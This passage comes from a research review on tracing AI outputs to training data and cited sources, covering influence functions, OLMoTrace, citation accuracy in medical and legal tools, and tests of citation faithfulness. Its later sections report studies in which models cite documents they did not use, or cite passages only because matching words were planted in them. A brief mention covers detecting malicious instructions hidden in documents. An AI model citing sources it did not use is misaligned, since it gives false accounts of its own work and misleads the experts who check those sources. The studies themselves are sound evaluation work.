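Finding those visits by hand is slow. A patient can have more than 100 encounters with a health system in a year, and a records system's search function often can't pick out the asthma-related ones. Luo proposes software that would trace each summary back through the database queries that produced it and display only the relevant records. This is a design and research plan, so it is not yet known whether the software would save doctors time or improve their decisions.

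### Describing the whole training dataset

An expert needs a description of the training data to tell whether the model learned from similar cases, because lineage for the case at hand does not show this. A common format is the *datasheet*, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed as a standard document to accompany a dataset. It covers matters such as the dataset's purpose, creation, contents and intended uses. Gebru's team designed datasheets mainly for developers.

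Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, adapted the format for people who use AI systems. Their version answered questions about how the data were collected, the demographics of the people in them, recommended uses, known problems and general information. They interviewed 17 people about an early version, then showed a revised one to 27 others. Each person saw descriptions of the data behind four systems, which dealt with bail decisions, facial expressions, university admissions and speech recognition.

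Two of the descriptions had obvious warning signs, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics, and two described fairly balanced data. Participants trusted the systems with warning signs less, rating them a median of 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, compared with 31 for the others. Eighteen of the 27 participants said the demographics influenced them most. One noticed that most of the people in the admissions data were Canadian and inferred that the system would be biased towards Canadian students.

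These results are encouraging but limited. The study's "experts" had experience of machine learning, for example from a university course, but were not judges or admissions officers. Anik and Bunt had no comparison group without explanations, and they measured trust and perceived fairness, not whether people could tell right outputs from wrong ones. Five participants trusted the systems more simply because they came with an explanation, and this reaction could make overreliance worse.

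Later work has looked at how to present information about training data. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) asked 39 people to critique an automated hiring system and found that presentation could affect how accurate their criticisms were. The 32 participants in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) preferred detailed descriptions, even though these took more mental effort.

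Some evidence also comes from healthcare experts, who tried to improve a prediction model by changing its training data in the experiments behind *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023). Those who saw explanations of the data did slightly better than those who saw explanations of the model, and those who saw both did best. But improving a model is a developer's task, and an explanation that helps with it may not help a doctor judge one patient's score.

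Even a good description of a dataset can leave out what a doctor needs. Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 patients, of whom 10% are over 85 and 5% are on dialysis. A doctor treating an 88-year-old on dialysis cannot tell from these figures whether the model learned from 500 such patients or none. She needs a count of patients who are both over 85 and on dialysis, so a tool that lets her search the dataset for similar patients would be more useful than a fixed summary.

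In medicine, such descriptions are often hard to find. Brereton, Malik and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science*, reviewed 21 papers and found that documentation practices were fragmented. They warn that developers often train and test a model on data from a single institution and assume, perhaps wrongly, that patients elsewhere will be similar.

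### Estimating which examples mattered

Training-data attribution estimates how a particular output would have changed if a given example had been missing from the training data, whereas a description of the dataset applies equally to every output. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take far too long.

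*Influence functions* estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training example, and z′ is the output to explain.
- L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts something. For a language model, the loss on a piece of text is low when the model considers that text likely.
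- ∇L is the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly.
- H is the *Hessian*, which describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one training example into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.
- The raised T means that the two lists are combined by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

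A positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss on z′, so the example helped the model produce that output. A negative score means that the example hindered the model from producing that output.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a model with one weight. Suppose such a model learns from 100 patients and predicts the same length of hospital stay for everyone. Its loss is half the squared error, so the best prediction is the average stay, which is 5 days. One training patient stayed 25 days, and a new patient stays 9 days.

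The gradient is the prediction minus the true value, which is 5 − 25 = −20 for the training patient and 5 − 9 = −4 for the new one. The Hessian is 1, so the influence is −4 × −20 = 80. Dividing by the 100 training patients gives 0.80, the estimated increase in the new patient's loss if the 25-day patient were removed. Actually removing that patient lowers the average to about 4.8 days and raises the loss by 0.83, close to the estimate.

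Tracing an output to individual training examples is much harder for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has found a true minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train a network that far, and the usual mathematical fixes change what the formula measures. Randomness in training can also change the effect of removing one example. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may make no difference, even though the model learned the fact from the group.

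The Hessian is also enormous. For a model with a billion weights, it has a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers approximate it. Some approximations still need an extra pass through the training data. To reduce computation, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences instead of the full dataset.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small language models. They removed all the training sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact and trained a second model on the rest. One pattern was the use of words like "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". If the original model had learned the pattern or fact and the second had not, the removed sentences were probably the source, and a good attribution method should rank them highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but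 they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

Earlier results for larger models were also mixed. Sindlinger's team cites a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, which used models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The 500 highest-ranked documents included ones supporting a fact in only 30% to 55% of cases, so an expert could read all 500 and still not find where the model might have learned the fact.

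In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on documents containing invented facts, including one about a made-up function that always returned the same value. Since the facts existed nowhere else, the model could only have learned them from those documents, which made it easier to establish which documents an output came from.

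An attribution method called TRAK ranked the correct document first about 90% of the time when the model had learned each fact from a single document. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were correct. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. These results are discouraging for medicine, where many documents may repeat the same advice and many others may have similar wording but a different meaning.

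BM25, a much simpler method, did well throughout. It is a standard search engine formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving more weight to rare words. It had an advantage here because the invented facts contained distinctive names, which ordinary medical advice often lacks.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. In the usual calculation, a word's gradient is multiplied by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the word that states the fact keeps only 1% of its gradient. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes what is left. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, although the main tests used a fairly small model and artificial facts.

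*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared training data attribution methods on three kinds of task and found that none was best at all of them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. A lawyer shown a list of "influential" documents should therefore ask how other methods ranked them.

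For now, training data attribution is more useful to a developer looking for suspect training examples than to a doctor deciding whether to accept an output, though even developers may not use it. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen et al., 2023), the practitioners interviewed were mostly unfamiliar with the technique, and end users were open to explanations based on training data but did not necessarily prioritize them.

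### Word-for-word matches

Searching for identical text is much faster than estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares a language model's answer with the model's entire training data. The training data for the institute's OLMo-2-32B-Instruct model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

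OLMoTrace uses an index called a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. To look up part of an answer, the software finds where that part would belong in the list, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The longest match must be next to that point, so the software doesn't need to scan the whole dataset.

The software repeats this search from every position in the answer and collects the longest matches. It then discards most of them, favoring long passages with unusual words over stock phrases. For a 458-token answer, it keeps 23 passages. It retrieves up to ten documents for each, uses BM25 to rank them by relevance, and highlights the matching words in the answer.

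In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about 4.5 seconds per answer on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage. The documents it found were only moderately relevant, with the top document averaging 1.82 out of 3 when scored by a language model.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. The model may have learned the same point from thousands of paraphrases, or put together a common phrase on its own. OLMoTrace searches only after the model has finished writing, unlike retrieval-augmented generation, where the model receives documents before it writes. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat the matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

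The difference matters when the training data are wrong. If a model repeats a dangerous dose from an old web page, OLMoTrace may find an exact match for the mistake. A match can also mislead when read out of context. The words "safe to use during pregnancy" could come from a sentence that begins "There is no evidence that this drug is". A pharmacist who opens the document would notice this, but one who sees only the highlighting might take the match as confirmation.

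The lack of a match proves little either, because small changes in wording can make the search miss copied text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name, but poorly on snippets longer than 15 tokens. An engineer could therefore have code copied from a program known to be faulty and see no useful match.

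### Secret, private and unreadable data

Most experts cannot use a tool like OLMoTrace on the models they use, because developers often keep their training data secret. The tool works with any language model, but whoever runs it needs all the training data. A company could run it on its own model without publishing the dataset, though each match would still reveal a piece of the training text.

Privacy is a separate obstacle. Liu and colleagues note that their tool could make personal information in the training data easier to find. The problem is more direct with a medical model, because showing a doctor the training patients who most influenced a score means showing her other people's records. A hospital could offer counts of similar patients instead, but for a rare disease even a count might identify someone. Privacy also limits research on lineage. Huynh's team had to simulate its credit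 and school systems because its partners could not share real personal data.

Users sometimes have access to data they cannot interpret. Most doctors, for example, cannot read electrical brain recordings. A lineage record could show them which electrode produced a recording, when it was made, and how the software filtered it, but not whether the signal itself was wrong.

Pairing the recording with something the doctor can check, such as a video or a nurse's note from the same time, might help. If the device classified a signal as severe tremor at 10:15, the doctor could then see whether the patient was actually shaking.

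## How are answers linked to source documents, and how often do the links hold?

Linking an answer to source documents is easier than tracing it to training data, because the system fetches the documents itself and can keep a list of them. An expert can open a link and check the claim. In tests published in 2026, the share of citations that fully supported their claims ranged from well under half to 100%, depending on the system, the questions and what the researchers counted. Some citations pointed to sources that did not exist, but in most of these tests the bigger problem was real sources that did not support the claim.

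### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a pharmacist asks a hospital's AI system whether a patient with kidney disease can take a new blood pressure drug. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it looks for relevant documents before answering.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the hospital's guidelines and drug labels into passages of perhaps a few hundred words each. A bad split can separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends with the usual dose and the next begins "Halve this in kidney disease", the system may fetch the dose without the warning. STARA, a research tool for searching US statutes, adds definitions, cross-references and the parent provision to each passage (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*).

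When the pharmacist asks her question, the software ranks the passages by relevance. It can count shared words, as BM25 does, or compare meanings using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage's is (0.6, 0.8), the software multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results, which gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage with the embedding (1, 0) scores 0.80 and ranks lower.

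The system then gives the language model the question and the top few passages, each with a label, and instructs it to answer from the passages and cite them. The model includes the labels in its answer as citation markers, and the interface turns each marker into a link.

Nothing in this process ensures that a claim matches its source. The model generates a citation marker the same way it generates any other text. It can also answer from what it learned in training and still cite a passage.

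Citations fail for different reasons. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about blood cancer patients from their records. The paper separates three kinds of failure: the record lacked the information, the search missed it, or the model had the right document but ignored or misread it. A better search engine would fix only the second kind.

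### Three ways of attaching a source

The simplest method is to let the model write its own citation markers, but it may choose the wrong marker or cite a document it never received. Software can catch the second mistake without assessing the medical content. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate patient records, checks whether the system had retrieved each record cited in its report.

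Another method is to match sources to the answer after the model has written it. A program splits the answer into small factual claims and looks for a passage that supports each one. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a medical system that does this and uses the results to improve the answer. Matching can expose unsupported claims, but a passage found afterwards does not show where the model got the claim.

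*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) refers to a 2025 comparison of adding citations while writing an answer and adding them afterwards. The comparison found a consistent trade-off between how much of the answer had citations and how often they were correct.

In a stricter method, the model selects a passage and the software copies it verbatim from the stored file, so the model cannot alter the words. Anthropic's Citations API helps developers check quotations this way by returning the exact character positions of the cited text.

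Quotations that a model writes out itself are less reliable. In *Evidotes* (2026), a tool that adds scientific evidence and personal stories to health posts, 77% of 621 quotations matched the source word for word. Another 19.5% were close paraphrases, and the remaining 20 were neither.

Even an exact quotation may not support the claim beside it. If the label reads "Reduce the dose in kidney disease" and the advice to the pharmacist is to halve it, the quotation supports a reduction but not that specific amount.

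### The Clinical Evidence Engine

*Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early proof of concept of this kind, which searched for research that could support or undermine a clinical recommendation. It ranked the abstracts of clinical trials and picked out the patients, treatments and outcomes in each, but did not write answers. The team included Qian Yang, whose later GPT-3 prototype showed doctors relevant studies next to an AI's suggestions.

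The team ranked the abstracts with a language model trained on medical text. It took the doctor's question and each abstract together as input and estimated the probability that they matched. The team had no real questions to train it on, so they made artificial ones by joining phrases that experts had marked in the abstracts. They trained the model on 4,000 abstracts and tested it on another 991.

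It classified 99.4% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 95.4% for keyword matching. But the artificial questions reused words from the abstracts, which made the test easier than a search in a doctor's own words. Half of the test pairs were also true matches, whereas almost every abstract in a real database is irrelevant to a given question. The model wrongly accepted 24 of 3,964 irrelevant pairs, or 0.6%. At that rate, a search through 100,000 irrelevant abstracts would return about 600 of them. Good ranking could push those to the bottom of the list, but the team had no suitable data to test the ranking.

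Picking out the key facts was harder. About 70% of the words the engine marked were right, and it found about 76% of the words it should have marked.

One of the paper's scenarios shows how a source can be relevant but give little support to the conclusion drawn from it. A nurse practitioner is assessing a 15-month-old girl for autism. Standard tests suggest autism, and a video-based AI puts the probability at 54%, but the girl has a secure attachment to her parents. The engine finds a trial report stating that autistic children's attachment behaviors closely resemble those of other children. The paper treats this as confirming the diagnosis, but if both groups form similar attachments, the girl's attachment is weak evidence either way.

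### Citation recall and citation precision

*Citation recall* is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose that the pharmacist's system gives this invented answer, with five claims and six citations:

| Claim | Citations | What the pharmacist finds |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose is 10 mg a day | Drug label; hospital guideline | Both support the claim |
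| Halve the dose in kidney disease | Drug label; review article | The label supports the claim; the article does not mention kidney disease |
| The drug raises potassium, so test within a week | Clinical trial | The trial supports the rise but not the timing |
| The drug is safe to take with lithium | Hospital guideline | The guideline does not mention lithium |
| Stop the drug the day before surgery | None | Nothing to check |

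Only the first two claims have full support, so citation recall is 2/5, or 40%. Three of the six citations fully support their claims, so citation precision is 3/6, or 50%.

The scores depend heavily on the scoring rules. Counting partial support as support would raise recall to 60% and precision to 67%. Excluding the surgery claim because it has no citation would raise recall from 40% to 50%, even though that claim is the hardest to check.

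Researchers also use the terms differently. The measure that *CliniCARE-Bench* calls claim-level precision counts a claim without a usable citation as unsupported, so it is closer to recall as defined here.

### How a citation can fail

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, recommends asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader plans to do. Software can often answer the first question. The second requires reading the source, and the third usually requires an expert.

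An outdated source can pass the first two checks. In the tests by Afane and colleagues, STARA cited a Michigan statute on how the state calculates unemployment benefits. The statute was still in the state's code, but the rule applied only to benefit years that began before October 2000. A retracted trial can cause the same problem in medicine, because the paper may still be online and contain the claim.

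Lawyers need to check whether a source fits the case, as well as its date. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must suit the jurisdiction, the court and the stage of the case. For example, an Ohio ruling may contain the exact statement cited but still not bind a Texas court.

One-sided evidence is harder to notice. Suppose two trials found that a drug helped and three found that it did not, but the search returned only the two favorable ones. An answer recommending the drug could have perfect citation recall and precision. The pharmacist could open every link without finding a mistake, so she would need to run her own search to find the other three trials.

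### Sources that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent a plausible title or web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten AI systems with access to search. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. Some of these dead links had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. They made up 3% to 13% of all links.

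Those ten systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which newer ones have since replaced, so the rates may not hold for current products. Dead links are also fairly easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the models cut their share of dead links to under 1%. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, but most of these links probably worked. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

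OpenEvidence, a search and answer service for doctors, has done well in tests of whether citations are real. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of questions about a type of children's surgery, found that all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations were real. Reviewers could not find 13 of DeepSeek's 39 citations or five of ChatGPT-4o's 33. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that OpenEvidence was the only AI tool tested that returned no invented citations.

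A citation to a real paper can still give the wrong author, year or title. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used guidelines for bone and joint surgery, found that 49% of the model's citations were fully correct, counting even small typing errors as mistakes. People make such mistakes too. Systematic reviews mentioned in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles.

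### Real sources that do not support the claim

Early results were poor. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI used a method called SourceCheckup to test GPT-4 with retrieval on medical questions. They found that the cited sources did not support 30% of its statements, and that nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Several groups have tested newer systems. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, using 3,611 health questions. For *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (2026), Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT 61 questions. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers unsolved research questions in biomedicine, and Onweller's team tested research reports on many subjects.

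| Study | System | Who judged support | Full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekenci and Altan | ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | Two urologists | 86% of sources |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, September 2026 | A classifier, corrected using human ratings | 57% of cited statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading commercial models, May 2026 | A language model | 39% to 77% of cited statements |
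| *OpenBioRQ* | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | A language model | 37% of real citations |

Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Testicular cancer has established guidelines that a chatbot can easily find, while an unsolved research question may have no paper that settles it. In *OpenBioRQ*, another 47% of the citations gave partial support and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it could have missed support in the full text.

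Onweller's team may have made the models look worse by applying a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The citation may have been meant for only some of them. Even so, the commercial models did much better on simpler checks. At least 94% of their links worked, and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. A busy reader who opened a link and saw a relevant page could easily assume that it supported the claim.

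A long list of references doesn't show that an answer is careful. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources as they gather more material.

ChatGPT's high score came from references it gave only after the urologists had saved each answer and asked for sources. Most of those sources fully supported the claims, and only six (2.6%) gave no support. Four of the 61 answers were still misleading, including one that overstated the role of radiotherapy.

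The estimate for AI Overviews is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. It also excludes uncited factual statements, which made up 21% of all statements in the overviews. Including them lowers the supported share to about 40%. In one unsupported answer, Google told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, although none of the cited pages said to do so.

About 18% of overviews on high-risk questions cited nothing, compared with 6% on low-risk ones. But many of the questions were much longer than a typical search, and the difference was smaller for short questions.

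Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with physicians' lists of what a good answer should contain. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher, and those with no citations scored about the same as the rest. Of the overviews for which physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% made at least one such claim. Checking statements against their sources can catch unsupported statements, but not mistakes in the sources or advice that the answer left out.

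### Products for lawyers

Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although legal publishers had once advertised retrieval as a way to prevent invented cases. Those figures are for older versions of the products.

Afane and colleagues tested newer tools in a study published in March 2026. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in US states and compared the answers with a survey by the US Department of Labor. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%.

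Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws in the survey, while Lexis+ AI found only 29%. But only half of Westlaw AI's yes answers were right, compared with 69% of Lexis+ AI's. Westlaw AI also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it.

Many of the wrong answers cited real statutes. For example, Westlaw AI answered that Alaska could recover overpaid food stamps by deducting money from unemployment benefits. It cited provisions on food stamps and child support, but none of them allowed the deduction. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that both companies' tools gave answers that sounded reasonable but often cited cases that did not support them.

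STARA scored 83%. It had answered yes in 181 cases where the official survey had no such law. The researchers followed its citations and found that STARA was right and the survey was wrong in 135 of those cases, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and the team did not recheck the commercial tools as fully.

STARA wrongly answered no 69 times, in some cases because a keyword filter had removed the relevant law before the model could read it. A lawyer can't catch these errors by checking citations, because an answer of no comes without a cited statute.

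Ideally, a tool would tell the lawyer when it could not find a suitable source. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with passages from US court opinions. Six language models had to choose which of five legal holdings, or rulings on a point of law, belonged in each passage. In 1,670 cases Demir removed the right holding, so the correct choice was "none of these". The models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those cases. Most were inexpensive and they ran on low reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better.

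Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the cases with no right answer, but it rejected the right holding in 26% of the cases that had one. Requiring a language model and one of these models to agree halved the language model's wrong citations. This leaves more cases for a lawyer to look up, which may be worthwhile when a wrong citation could end up in a court filing.

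Such filings are now common. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. The tracker does not count filings in which lawyers used AI without a problem, so these numbers cannot be used to work out an error rate.

### Products for clinicians

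In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, without knowing which system had written which answer. For source quality, the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won was 39 percentage points higher than the share it lost.

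That result is weak evidence that its citations are correct. The main analysis used physicians who saw the answers without citations, though the results were similar for those who saw both. Half of the submissions took about two minutes or less, which is little time to read two answers and check their sources. Physicians who rated the same pair of answers agreed little more than by chance on which was easier to verify. OpenEvidence also supplied the main set of questions and ran the survey, following a plan agreed with the researchers.

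*Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence for MIRROR, a system that answers questions about hormone disorders from a curated collection of medical sources. A clinical reviewer who had not helped develop the system checked 60 of its answers to exam-style questions. In every case the source was in the collection, the system had represented the passage accurately, and the evidence supported the answer. With only 60 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%. Exam questions also have settled answers, so the system may do worse on patients whose problems the collection does not cover.

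## Did the model use the source it cites?

Reading a cited passage can show that it supports a claim, but not that the model used it. In a 2026 test of six small language models, 1% to 16% of the claims that researchers could check came from the model's memory instead of the documents it had received. Most of the models cited documents for these claims anyway. Evidence on the leading commercial models is scarcer and less direct. How much this matters depends on what an expert wants to learn from a citation.

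### Right source, wrong reason

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and retrieves two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. The reader can't tell from the text whether the model took the answer from that document or already knew it from training and then picked a document that agreed, which would be post-rationalization.

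Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Checking for a causal effect means asking whether the model would have said the same thing if the document had been different, for example whether it would still have answered "Berlin" if the document had named Bonn.

Wallat and colleagues describe citations as unfaithful by design if the system adds them after the model has finished its answer. Citations that the model produces while writing may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

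### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer with citations. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase from the answer for which it had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase to the end of a different document, and asked again. The phrase without context doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites the altered document is probably just matching words.

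The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The researchers did not run a comparison without the pasted phrase, so the model might have made some of those citations anyway.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added the comparison. They used a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which received five passages with each question and had to end every sentence with one citation. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer onto the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. They left the passage that supported the sentence where it was.

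One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary.

The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage. It also includes three models that other researchers made by training the same base model further.

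| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Without the four planted words, the rate is zero, so these figures needed no comparison run. Without those words, the prompt is identical to the original, and in this setup the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Its original answer did not cite that passage for that sentence.

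The comparison matters a great deal for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. On NQ, Khan and Bhuyan chose only such passages, so without the planted words the model had cited them in all 69 cases. With the planted words, it cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 58 cases, or 84%. The 84% is therefore not evidence of rampant post-rationalization, since the citation rate did not rise when the words were added. The 55% that Wallat's team reported also came from passages the model had already cited, so it is hard to interpret.

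The three other models had learned to search through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for reaching the correct final answer. That training did not make their citations more faithful. Eleven of the 12 comparisons with the base model showed no clear difference, and R-Search did worse on RAGTruth in the twelfth. The experiment could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points. It also gave the models fixed passages, even though they had been trained to run their own searches.

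Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more basic weakness in the probe. Once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer only from the passages has some reason to cite it. A change in citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have learned about Ledger from the article both times and merely cited the wrong number. So the probe measures how easily matching words can lead the model to cite the wrong passage, which is not quite the same as whether the model used its source.

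### Changing a fact in the source

A more direct test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it repeated the false value, and had answered from memory if it gave the original.

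For a question about the Seljuk Empire, the altered passages gave 1866 as the starting date. Qwen2.5-7B still gave its original answer, 1037, and cited two of the passages. When other passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in the largest, which has about 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

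These percentages depend on how far the researchers moved the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when they changed a date by two to five years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Ignoring a wildly wrong date is arguably reasonable, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, which included the false date, the date it had learned in training, and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

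Small mistakes in the method can also distort the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Fixing this cut the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The team also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance at identifying the claims the model had made from memory. The paper argues that this is because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, but in this experiment the altered passages gave a different date from the answer, and the software didn't detect the difference. A careful reader who opened the link would have seen it. Without the alteration, the passage would have agreed with the answer, and she would have had no reason for suspicion.

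### Taking passages away

Another approach is to remove parts of the source and measure how much less likely the model is to give the same answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find the sentences that caused a statement, which may differ from the sentences that support it. For example, if a model misreads a drug label, no sentence supports its claim, but removing sentences can still identify the one it misread.

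A pharmacist's system might read a drug label and a review article, then advise halving a dose. The model might give this advice a probability of 0.90 with both documents, 0.88 without the article and 0.20 without the label. ContextCite converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which changes near 0 and 1 count for more. The result is 2.2 with both documents, 2.0 without the article and −1.4 without the label, so the article scores about 0.2 and the label about 3.6.

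Removing every sentence in turn would take too long for a large set of documents. ContextCite instead removes random groups of sentences, then scores each sentence so that the scores, added together, best predict the results. In one example it needed only 32 runs for 98 sentences. In tests on two small models, it also ranked malicious instructions hidden in a document as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

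As with training data, removing a source is a poor test when the same fact appears elsewhere. If the label and the hospital guideline both give the usual dose as 10 mg, deleting either one may not change the model's answer.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long documents with charts and tables. For about one in five of the questions they sampled, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the location marked as the source. The share was over half for financial reports. They then tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on questions whose facts appeared more than once.

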